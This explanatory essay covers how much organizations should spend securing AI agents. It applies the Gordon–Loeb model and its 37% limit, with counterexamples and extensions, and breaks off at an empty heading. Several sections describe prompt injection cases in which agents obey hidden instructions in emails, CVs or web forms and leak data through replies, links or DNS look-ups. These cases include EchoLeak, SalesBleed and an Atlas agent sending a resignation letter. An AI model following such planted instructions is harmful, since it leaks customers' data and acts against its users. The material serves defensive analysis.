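# How much to spend on securing deployed AI agents: what security economics can and cannot say

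## The spending decision and the risk it concerns

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Organizations use agents to answer customers, update sales records and write software. For this work an agent needs access to private data and some power to act, and an attacker who can steer the agent can use both. Organizations that deploy agents therefore have to choose how much to spend on protecting them. Security economics, the field that studies such choices, treats this spending as an investment whose return is the losses it prevents.

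The money pays for controls, meaning any measures that lower the probability or size of a loss, such as restricted permissions or monitoring.

### How much is enough

The common answer, to spend "as much as possible" on securing agents, sets no limit because the main risk can't be eliminated. That risk is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker and not its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. OpenAI, which sells agents, made much the same admission in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

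Spending as much as possible would also ruin the agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Some defences that police the agent's actions pushed computing costs up to three times the baseline, and others refused so much that the agent became useless for complex work. Taken literally, "as much as possible" means switching the agent off. That is sometimes right, and David C suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. But most organizations asking about budgets have already decided to have an agent.

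"Whatever the regulator requires" fails for a different reason. Rules and official guidance mostly describe steps, not how much to spend on them. David C's list, which follows a European baseline standard for AI security, covers staff awareness, secure design, techniques that make injection harder, and monitoring, but gives no amount. One company could satisfy all four items with a training day and a log file, while another could spend millions on them. Companies must meet the legal minimum, but that minimum may be the same for an agent that reads public product manuals as for one that reads medical files.

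Economists start from the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach in a given period multiplied by what the breach would cost. If a company estimates a 2% chance of a breach each year and a cost of $500,000, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Insurers split the same quantity into frequency, which is how often losses happen, and severity, which is how large each one is. Here the frequency is one breach in fifty years and the severity is $500,000. A company that suffers ten $1,000 incidents a year has the same expected loss, but it can treat the $10,000 as a running cost. The first company will probably lose nothing for years and may then lose $500,000 in a week.

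Suppose the first company buys protection in steps of $1,000 a year. The figures are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which each step buys less protection than the one before.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by the latest $1,000 | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | 1.2% | $6,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
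| $2,000 | 0.9% | $4,500 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| $3,000 | 0.75% | $3,750 | $750 | $6,750 |

The company should stop at $2,000. Spending another $1,000 would make it safer, but would reduce expected loss by only $750. Marginal reasoning means spending more only as long as the next dollar reduces expected loss by more than a dollar. The $3,000 package should therefore be compared with the $2,000 package, not with spending nothing. Compared with spending nothing, it cuts expected loss by $6,250, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that it pays for itself twice over, even though the last $1,000 costs more than it saves. The Gordon–Loeb model, the best-known formula in security economics, applies the same rule to a smooth curve instead of four rows.

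Controls can also reduce the severity of a breach. If the chance of a breach stays at 2% but the company caps the number of customer records that one breach can expose, cutting its cost from $500,000 to $250,000, the expected loss falls by $5,000. Halving the chance of a breach would save the same amount. David C, who approaches the problem from the engineering side, also concludes that the best anyone can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or the impact of attacks.

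Expected loss treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain bill of $10,000, but a company that could not survive the large loss would gladly pay more than $10,000 a year to be rid of the risk, which is the reason to buy insurance. The premium is the price of cover, the deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $300,000, a $500,000 breach leaves the company $200,000 out of pocket. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes coverage of prompt injection losses under ordinary cyber policies as contested.

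### How an agent comes to leak data

The AI industry has no settled definition of an agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The agents that matter for security budgets are those that work with little supervision.

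An agent runs in a loop, which Wang and colleagues describe step by step. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request go into the model's working text. The model chooses a tool and writes a call to it, such as an inbox search. The tool runs and its output joins the working text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The developer's rules, the user's request and an email from a stranger can therefore all end up in the same text.

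Separators in the text mark which part came from whom, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently. David C compares this problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs it. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

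An agent increases the risk because it can act on what it reads. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in the agent inside its Atlas browser, and one attack it found began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

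Theft is the more common worry. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named the combination of abilities that lets prompt injection cause data exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of private data out of an organization. The agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it can send data out. Email is only one of many ways to send data out. If an agent can load an image from the web, or just show the user a link to click, an attacker can have it write stolen data into the web address.

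The trifecta is useful for budgeting because it replaces a vague fear with a checklist. An agent that lacks any one of the three abilities may still misbehave, but an attacker cannot use it to extract private data by this route. Removing an ability is therefore about the strongest control available, though it makes the agent less useful, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. For an email agent, the Forum suggests milder restrictions, such as reading mail only from trusted senders, opening only part of the inbox, or writing only to approved recipients.

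Who pays for the protection also varies. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers have found this kind of hole since 2023. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. An organization that buys a finished agent gets these fixes from its vendor, but one that connects its own mix of tools to a model has no vendor to fix such holes and so pays for more of the protection itself.

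### EchoLeak, and the missing loss

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it based on the account of Aim Security, the start-up that found it. An attacker sends an employee a harmless-looking email that contains instructions meant for Copilot. When Copilot scans the employee's mail in the background, it follows the instructions, searches internal files for sensitive material, and then conceals where the instructions came from. The employee does not have to click on anything, and Aim called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

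Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot before they found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed it by the time Aim published on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said five months was a long time for this sort of fix, and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem.

Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The flaw's entry (CVE-2025-32711) in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". None of these accounts names a victim or gives a figure for losses.

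That is decent evidence, but it has weaknesses. Microsoft was speaking about its own product. CISA made its assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure. The entry was still there when CISA's part of the record last changed, in November 2026, but nothing in it indicates that CISA reassessed. Victims could also easily miss an attack that conceals its source. The fair reading is that nobody has reported a loss from EchoLeak, and that Microsoft, which runs the service, is better placed than its customers to know whether one occurred.

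The published figures for EchoLeak are hard to use in a budget. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because its analysts, unlike Microsoft's, did not count any effect beyond the vulnerable component or any tampering with data. Both scores rate technical seriousness, not the size of a loss in dollars, which is what insurers mean by severity. GCVE also lists a statistical forecast of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the following 30 days. On 16 November 2026 that forecast was about 7%, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers some seventeen months earlier. An expected-loss calculation that used this figure as a frequency would be badly misleading.

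A lack of incidents so far is also weak evidence that their frequency is zero. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools to attack agents through the content the agents read, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### The example agent

The running example is a customer-support agent. It reads email sent to a company's support address, queries the customer database for whatever it needs, and replies without an employee's approval.

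A customer support agent with access to the customer database has all three parts of the trifecta, because anyone can send it untrusted content, the database is private, and its replies can carry data out. An attacker might write in about a late delivery and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. If the agent complies, the company sends the attacker the data in an ordinary support email.

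Salesforce customers had something close to this in production. Salesforce's Agentforce agents work inside the software where companies keep their sales and customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack called SalesBleed, which the security firm Zenity found. The attacker put instructions in a public contact form, and the text went straight into the customer records. When an agent later processed the record routinely, it followed the instructions, queried company names and deal sizes, and sent them out disguised as the look-ups that computers make to find web addresses. This got past a Salesforce safeguard that strips untrusted links. Gruss had named Agentforce in June 2025 as a product where EchoLeak's underlying problem might appear. Zenity reported its finding in June 2026, and Salesforce finished the fix on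 18 August. Poireault mentions no victim or loss.

The support agent is harder to protect than an office assistant because it has to read mail from strangers. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would shut out new customers. Replying only to addresses already on file would stop an outsider, but an attacker could get around this by opening an account. Letting the agent see only the sender's record would block this theft, but the agent could not then help a customer asking about a gift that someone else had ordered.

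## The Gordon–Loeb model

The company that bought protection in steps of $1,000 could find its stopping point because the table listed what each step achieved. Real companies have no such table. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb replaced the table with a formula that gives the chance of a breach at every level of spending. They then used calculus to find the point past which another dollar of spending reduces expected losses by less than a dollar. They meant the model for any information that a firm wants to protect, such as a customer list or a strategic plan.

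### The ingredients

Three numbers describe the information before the firm spends anything new on security. The threat probability p is the chance that someone attacks it during the period. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The loss l is what a successful attack costs. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss, E = pvl. For the customer-support agent, with a period of one year, p is the chance that someone emails it hidden instructions, v is the chance that the agent obeys them and customer data gets out, and l is the cost of that leak to the firm.

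The firm chooses a fourth number, z, which is the amount it spends on extra protection. The breach probability function S(z, v) gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb do not claim to know the true S. They ask only that it meet three conditions:

- S(z, 0) = 0. An invulnerable system stays invulnerable at any level of spending. Their example is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe and which nobody can use.
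- S(0, v) = v. If the firm spends nothing more, the vulnerability stays where it was.
- S falls as z rises, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Enough money can push S as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

The model's results depend mostly on the condition of diminishing returns. This condition excludes any control with a set-up cost, because even the first dollar must buy some safety. Gordon and Loeb defend it by assuming the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so a little more money pays for a little more of their time. The condition also implies that no amount of spending makes a system perfectly safe, which fits prompt injection.

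Other simplifications matter more for agents. The firm can lower v but not p or l, so the model has no direct place for a cap on how many customer records one breach can expose, though a company can account for the cap by reducing l and running the calculation again. The model also allows for only one attack per period, whereas an attacker can send the same malicious email to a support address a hundred times. If each email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. For an agent, v therefore has to cover a whole year of attempts.

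The firm in the model is risk-neutral, so only the expected loss matters to it. Gordon and Loeb consider this assumption reasonable for most security decisions but not for catastrophic losses, which they exclude. A risk-averse firm would spend more.

Finally, the model covers a single period, so a company cannot react to attacks. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, simulated a company that faces bursts of attacks and can raise its spending as they come. Starting from no added protection, this adaptive policy beat a plan that ignored the bursts by less than 1% if that plan used the correct average number of attacks. It beat a plan that assumed fewer than half the true number by 8% to 11%. Getting the average wrong did far more damage than ignoring the timing, and nobody knows the average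 for AI agents.

### The stopping point

Spending z reduces the expected loss from vpl to S(z, v)pl. The net benefit is that reduction minus the cost:

(v − S(z, v))pl − z

At first each dollar saves more than a dollar and the net benefit climbs. Diminishing returns then slow the climb, and after a single peak the net benefit falls. At the peak, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. Writing S′ for the change in S per extra dollar, and z* for the best amount, the condition is

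−S′(z*, v) × pl = 1

This is the marginal rule from the $1,000 steps, applied to steps of any size. So for a given vulnerability, the firm should spend more when the data are worth more. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

An actual figure requires an actual formula for S. Gordon and Loeb offer two families, which they label class I and class II. In class I the spending sits in the divisor:

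S(z, v) = v/(az+1)^b

Here a and b measure how effective the spending is, with a above 0 and b at least 1. When b = 1, spending 1/a dollars halves the vulnerability, and spending 2/a dollars cuts it to a third.

The best amount takes three lines of algebra. The firm wants to minimize its total cost, which is the remaining expected loss plus the spending:

E/(az+1)^b + z

Setting the rate of change to zero gives

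(az+1)^(b+1) = abE

and solving for z gives

z* = ((abE)^(1/(b+1)) − 1)/a

The product abE is the number of dollars of expected loss that the first dollar of spending removes. If it is 1 or less, the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero. This can happen because the expected loss is small or because the controls are weak.

In this divisor family, the answer depends on p, v and l only through their product, E. A company that cannot separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds can still use the formula if it has an estimate of the two combined.

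### The example agent

Suppose the customer-support agent has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would cost $4 million, close to the published averages for a company data breach. The expected loss E is then $200,000 a year. Suppose also that b = 1 and a = 0.0001, so that the first $10,000 of security spending halves the probability of a breach. These assumed values give the later calculations a common starting point.

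The first dollar spent reduces expected loss by abE = $20, so some spending is worthwhile. The formula gives optimal spending of z* = (√20 − 1)/0.0001, or about $34,700.

| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | 2.5% | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| $20,000 | 1.7% | $66,700 | $86,700 |
| $34,700 | 1.1% | $44,700 | $79,400 |
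| $50,000 | 0.8% | $33,300 | $83,300 |

The total cost changes little near the optimum, so the last few thousand dollars are not worth arguing over. A company that spent $50,000 would be only about $3,900 a year worse off than one that spent the optimal amount. Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, found the same for a generic US business. They simulated its yearly losses from public breach records and calculated an expected loss of $23,647 and an optimal investment of $5,103. Spending less than half the optimum, or nearly twice the optimum, gave up only about 14% of the net benefit.

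Return on security investment, the net saving per dollar spent, is a popular measure, but it can mislead. In their figures it was highest, at about $6, for the smallest outlay they tried, $1,182, and only $2.30 at the best amount. A manager who chose the outlay with the highest return would spend far too little, because the return is always highest on the first few dollars.

The average also doesn't show how large a loss can be. In the worst 5% of the simulated years, Carfora and Orlando's company lost at least $135,000, nearly six times its expected loss. The support agent's remaining expected loss of $44,700 comes from a one-in-ninety chance of losing $4 million.

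### Why a very weak system may deserve nothing

In class II the spending sits in the exponent:

S(z, v) = v^(az+1)

Since v is below 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. How much smaller depends on where it starts. Squaring a vulnerability of 0.5 gives 0.25, but squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so the same money that halves the risk for a middling system barely helps a very weak one. The best amount is

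z* = ln(aE ln(1/v)) / (a ln(1/v))

and it is zero whenever aE ln(1/v) is 1 or less. Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with a = 0.00001 and pl = $400,000, where pl is the expected loss if every attack succeeded. The table works their case through for four levels of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Saved by the first $50,000 | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $15,500 | $0 |
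| 30% | $120,000 | $54,300 | $30,600 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $58,600 | $47,100 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $18,500 | $0 |

The system with by far the largest expected loss gets no security spending. Gordon and Loeb consider spending worthwhile only when vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much to be profitable, as *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) explains.

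Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and business contacts know about the sale that watching all of them would be very expensive, and watching only a few would achieve little. An agent with many ways to send data out may be in a similar position, since an attacker who finds one closed can use another.

In the exponent family, the best amount to spend can fall abruptly as vulnerability rises. For the support agent, with its expected loss of $200,000 and a = 0.0001, the best amount is about $70,700 if attacks are rare and succeed 90% of the time. At a 95% success rate, with the same expected loss, it drops to about $5,000, and above roughly 95.1% it is zero. Nobody can measure an agent's vulnerability finely enough to tell these cases apart.

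A result of zero means that more of this kind of protection is poor value, but it does not mean that the company should run the agent unprotected. The company could still remove some of the agent's access or decide not to deploy it, which are options the model does not cover.

The divisor family never produces this result, because there spending cuts every vulnerability by the same proportion, so a weaker system always justifies at least as much money. Which family is right is an empirical question about how controls behave. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) also finds that a weaker system can justify less spending, using a different model. Its example is a manufacturer that buys protection for twenty databases in steps of $1 million, and it assumes that spending is more effective on the weakest databases, where easy fixes are still available. Among the databases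 worth $100 million, the one with a 60% vulnerability gets $4 million and the one with an 80% vulnerability gets only $3 million, because $3 million has already reduced the weaker database's risk to almost nothing. In both examples, how much to spend depends more on how much risk the next dollar removes than on how large the risk is.

### The 37% limit

The model's most famous result is that, for both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

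The exponent family shows most clearly where the number comes from. There, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. Let k be the amount of money that divides the remaining risk by e. When the remaining expected loss is R, the next dollar saves R/k dollars, so the firm should stop when R has fallen to k. Getting from E down to k costs k × ln(E/k). As a share of the expected loss, that is

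z*/E = ln(x)/x, where x = E/k

When x is 1, the controls are so expensive that the firm buys none, and the share is zero. When x is very large, the controls are so cheap that a small sum removes most of the expected loss, and the share is close to zero. The share peaks at x = e, where it equals 1/e. A firm at the peak spends 37% of its original expected loss and still has 37% left, so even with optimal spending its total expected cost is about three quarters of the original loss.

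For the divisor family with b = 1, the limit is lower. If u is the fraction of the original risk that remains after the firm spends the best amount, the firm spends a share u(1 − u) of the expected loss. This share is at most a quarter, which it reaches when aE = 4 and the best amount removes exactly half the risk. For the example agent, u is about 0.22 and the share is 17%. For larger b, the maximum share is (b/(b+1))^(b+1), which is 30% for b = 2 and 35% for b = 10, and approaches 37% as b grows.

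The limit is a maximum, though people often quote it as a recommendation. For the example agent it is $200,000/e, or about $73,600, more than twice the best amount. Spending the full $73,600 instead of the best amount would cut the chance of a breach to 0.6%, but it would raise the company's total cost from $79,400 to about $97,500. The extra $38,900 would remove only $20,800 of expected loss. Carfora and Orlando's business should spend 22% of its expected loss, and Gordon and Loeb say the right figure is typically much less than 37%.

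A second misreading applies the percentage to the whole security budget. The variable z counts only spending beyond existing protection, as Gordon, Loeb and Zhou point out, and v and E describe the risk that remains with that protection in place. Suppose the company already pays $60,000 a year for the staff and software that keep the support agent's breach probability down to 5%. Adding the $34,700 brings the total to $94,700, which is 47% of the $200,000 expected loss. This is consistent with the model, because the $200,000 is the expected loss that remains after the company spends the first $60,000. Protection that the agent's vendor supplies for free also belongs to the baseline, not to z.

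The limit is most useful for checking proposals. If a vendor wants $150,000 a year to protect an agent with an expected loss of $200,000, the purchase is hard to justify under the model unless the vendor expects a larger loss. Lelarge extended the limit to a wider group of breach probability functions, but other researchers have built functions for which it does not hold.

### How much a dollar buys

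Expected loss gets most of the attention, but the optimal spending also depends on a, the effectiveness of each dollar spent. The example agent, with b = 1 and the same $200,000 expected loss, shows how much a matters.

| Cost of halving the risk (1/a) | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Chance of a breach afterwards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | 0% | 5% | $200,000 |
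| $100,000 | $41,400 | 21% | 3.5% | $182,800 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 25% | 2.5% | $150,000 |
| $10,000 | $34,700 | 17% | 1.1% | $79,400 |
| $2,500 | $19,900 | 10% | 0.6% | $42,200 |

The optimal budget is between about $35,000 and $50,000 a year whether controls need $10,000 or $100,000 to halve the risk. But the weaker controls leave more risk, and a company that spends the optimal amount on them still has a 3.5% chance of a $4 million breach each year. Once controls are weak enough, the optimal budget falls quite suddenly to zero, so a company that overrates its controls may be spending $40,000 a year when it should spend nothing.

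The example agent's values, a = 0.0001 and b = 1, match those used by Callegaro and colleagues, which go back to a calibration on synthetic data. Carfora and Orlando drew on the same line of work for a value of a four times as large, while the illustration in the 2002 article used one a tenth as large. None of these values describes AI agents. Naldi and Flamini (2017), in *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches*, propose a way for a firm to estimate its own values, and they call the problem "an elusive issue".

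Evidence for the model as a whole is also thin. A summary by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) describes it as at least partially confirmed by empirical tests. Gordon was more guarded in an ActiveCyber interview, *Learn the Fundamentals of the Gordon Loeb Cyber Investment Model*. He said that a simple simulation had validated the model, but that it is difficult to test in a real organization because it deals in expected values, which show up only over many repeated trials. More recently, in *Risk Matters*, Gordon (2025) conceded that there is no definitive answer to how much to spend. He still recommends the model as a framework, but notes that AI now helps both attackers and defenders and has made the contest between them faster and harder to predict. The 2002 model leaves out that contest, since its attackers do not change their methods when the firm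 improves its defences.

Naldi and Flamini's method needs a record of what the firm spent on security and what it lost to breaches in each period. A company that has run a support agent for one year without a known breach has only one spending figure and a loss of zero.

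## When the 37% limit holds and when it fails

A company that cannot estimate its own breach probability function could still rely on the 37% limit if the limit held for every function its controls might follow. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit only for their two families of functions. They proved a much weaker limit from their three conditions alone, that the best amount to spend is less than the whole expected loss. They left open whether 37% was the true maximum.

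People now apply the limit to AI agents without that caveat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends spending no more than a third of the expected harm on reviewing and restricting an agent's actions, and treats anything above that as over-insuring. It mentions "broad assumptions" about how spending reduces risk but does not name them. If those assumptions fail, a company following this advice could turn down protection worth buying.

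### Controls that break the limit

In 2006 Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered the open question with a counterexample. His function is

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/c)^m

for spending below c, and zero from there on. Here c is the sum that removes the risk completely, and m, which must be above 2, sets how steeply the first dollars cut it. The best amount can reach ((m − 1)/m)^(m − 1) of the expected loss. That share is 44% when m is 3. It approaches 50% as m falls towards 2, and 37% as m grows.

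Gordon and Loeb's conditions don't allow spending to remove a risk completely, so Willemson adjusted the curve. He kept it unchanged until just past the best amount to spend, then attached a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The best amount stays the same, and the new curve meets all the original conditions. He also showed that if the rate at which returns diminish may change abruptly, the share can come close to 100%, with a curve that is almost a straight line. If spending $190,000 removes a $200,000 risk at a steady rate, each dollar saves slightly more than a dollar, so the company should spend the full $190,000.

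When the best amount to spend is above the 37% limit, a company that stops at the limit may still lose little. With the example agent's expected loss of $200,000, m = 3 and c = $266,700, the best amount is $88,900, and the total cost is $148,100 a year. Stopping at the limit would raise the total cost to $149,500, only $1,400 more.

The 37% limit fails by a wider margin when a control does little until the company has spent a lot on it. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples. Hausken replaced diminishing returns with other shapes, including the S-curve, where early spending reduces risk a little, further spending reduces it a lot, and the last spending again reduces it only a little. The invented figures below follow an S-curve, again for an expected loss of $200,000.

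| Yearly spending | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $190,000 | $240,000 |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| $150,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |

The company should spend $100,000, half its expected loss. If it treated 37% as a ceiling, it would reject the purchase and be $60,000 a year worse off. The marginal rule also gives the wrong answer here, because a company that judged the first $50,000 on its own would spend nothing. The right budget jumps from zero to the full $100,000 once the expected loss passes $125,000.

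### The condition that restores it

Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge in the same year showed that the limit holds again if the breach probability function is also log-convex in spending. This means that each extra dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller share.

Diminishing returns is a weaker requirement than log-convexity. It requires each extra dollar to remove no more risk than the last, while log-convexity requires each extra dollar to remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk. The table compares the divisor family (b = 1) with Willemson's function (m = 3), each starting from a risk of 100. A step is 1/a dollars for the divisor family and c/4 dollars for Willemson's function.

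| Step | Divisor family: risk left | Share of remaining risk removed | Willemson's function: risk left | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 42 | 58% |
| 2 | 33 | 33% | 12.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 25 | 25% | 1.6 | 88% |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 0 | 100% |

Both controls show diminishing returns. With Willemson's, equal steps of spending remove 58 points of risk, then 30, then 11, then 2. But each step removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the last, so the control is not log-convex. In Gordon and Loeb's exponent family that percentage stays constant, which is just enough to be log-convex.

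Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains after the company has spent the best amount, z*. At that point the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what is left. Under log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Undoing the spending dollar by dollar therefore raises the expected loss from R to at least R × e^(z*/R), and this cannot exceed the original expected loss E. Writing y for z*/R, that gives

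z*/E ≤ y × e^(−y)

The right-hand side is largest when y = 1, where it equals 1/e.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a company can choose from a list of independent controls, each of which multiplies the chance of a breach by its own factor, so that two controls that each stop 90% of attacks together let 1% through. The company buys the best value first, so the share of remaining risk that each dollar removes falls as it works down the list. The argument requires that the company can buy half of a control for half the price. If the only control on sale costs $90,000 and removes 95% of a $200,000 risk, the company should buy it, even though it costs 45% of the expected loss. Controls that work only in combination, such as blocks on each of the ways an agent can send data out, also violate log-convexity.

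Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the rule can fail outside Lelarge's assumptions. It is unknown how often real controls fall outside them. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions matched any real control, and his own function has no better evidence behind it. Still, the limit looks like a fair default for a budget of many small, separate measures, but it is a poor reason to refuse one large purchase.

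### Companies that cannot absorb the loss

Lelarge's proof covers only a risk-neutral company. Suppose the company running the support agent has $5 million of capital and its owners judge losses by percentage (logarithmic utility), so that falling from $2 million to $1 million is as bad as falling from $1 million to $500,000. A breach would take four-fifths of the capital, and the company would pay up to $387,000 a year to eliminate the risk, nearly twice the expected loss. If $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend on protection rises from $34,700 for a risk-neutral company to about $52,900 for this one. If halving the chance takes $50,000, the best amount rises from $50,000 to about $88,400, or 44% of the expected loss. Risk aversion alone can therefore push the best amount above the 37% limit, even with a log-convex function.

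For a company with $500 million of capital, the same breach costs less than 1% of that capital, so the risk-neutral answer is close enough. More cautious companies also don't always spend more on controls. That money is gone even if the breach happens anyway, so when a breach stays likely even with controls, a cautious company may prefer to keep the cash or buy insurance, which pays out if the breach happens.

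### Costs that fall on others

When the support agent leaks customer records, some of the losses fall on customers, who may be defrauded or spend time preventing fraud. Economists call such losses to outsiders externalities. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added them to the model in 2015, and the 37% limit still holds if the expected loss includes everyone's losses. The best level of spending for society is then at most 37% of the combined expected losses of the company and everyone else.

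If a breach of the support agent costs customers and partners $2 million on top of the company's $4 million, the total expected loss is $300,000 a year. The ceiling rises from $73,600 to $110,400, which is 55% of the company's own expected loss. Once the cost to others is more than about 1.7 times the company's own, the ceiling exceeds the company's entire expected loss. The best amount to spend rises less, from $34,700 to $44,800, because in the divisor family with b = 1 it grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

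A company that counts only its own losses will spend the smaller sum unless law or contracts make it pay for the rest. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge the size of the external costs and the share that the legal system puts back on firms. They also extended the model to attacks that one firm's defences divert to another. Defences that divert attacks are worth more to the buyer than to society, so accounting for externalities doesn't always justify a larger budget.

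A company's risk also depends partly on what other companies do. Athey, Gandal and Moore (2026) argue in *Systemic Cyber Risk* that firms have concentrated their risk in a small set of shared products, which gives attackers strong reasons to target those products. They judge that this has more than cancelled out the improvement in individual defences. Companies that build agents on the same few AI models share this kind of exposure. Each company's chance of a breach depends partly on how attractive the shared supplier is to attackers, which the company can't change by spending more on its own protection.

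### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but attackers can look at the defences and decide whether to attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) recasts the model as a game in which the defender invests first, then the attacker sees the improved defences and chooses the most profitable level of effort. Both sides are rational and risk-neutral, and the breach probability function is still log-convex.

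A simplified version with invented figures shows what changes. Suppose someone is certain to attack the support agent once a year if the attack is profitable. The attack costs $500 to mount, and the stolen data would sell for $50,000, so it is profitable only if its chance of success is above 1%. Spending $40,000 on the example agent's controls cuts that chance from 5% to 1%. Spending slightly more makes the attack unprofitable, so the company's total cost is about $40,000. The standard formula recommends $34,700, which leaves the chance at 1.1% and the total cost at $79,400. This is about $5,300 too little to deter the attacker, because the formula treats the threat as fixed.

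Deterrence depends on the attacker's costs, which the defender doesn't control. If the cost of an attack fell from $500 to $250, the company would have to spend $90,000 to make attacks unprofitable. Spending $34,700 and accepting the remaining expected loss would cost $79,400 in total, so the company should go back to that. At an attack cost of $290, deterrence takes about $76,200 and is still the cheapest choice, even though it is 38% of the expected loss. Log-convexity doesn't guarantee the 37% limit here, because the last few dollars of spending remove all the remaining risk at once.

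In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) split the budget for defending an AI system between finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing them after a compromise. Depending on each side's costs, the best plan funds both, only one, or neither. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely, a benefit that Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out. Majumdar and Chavan also prove that steady testing and repair eventually close every weakness if the number of possible attacks is finite, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when a model can accept longer and longer text, testing may eventually reach each attack but still leave some attack open at every moment.

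### Bursts of attacks and ageing protection

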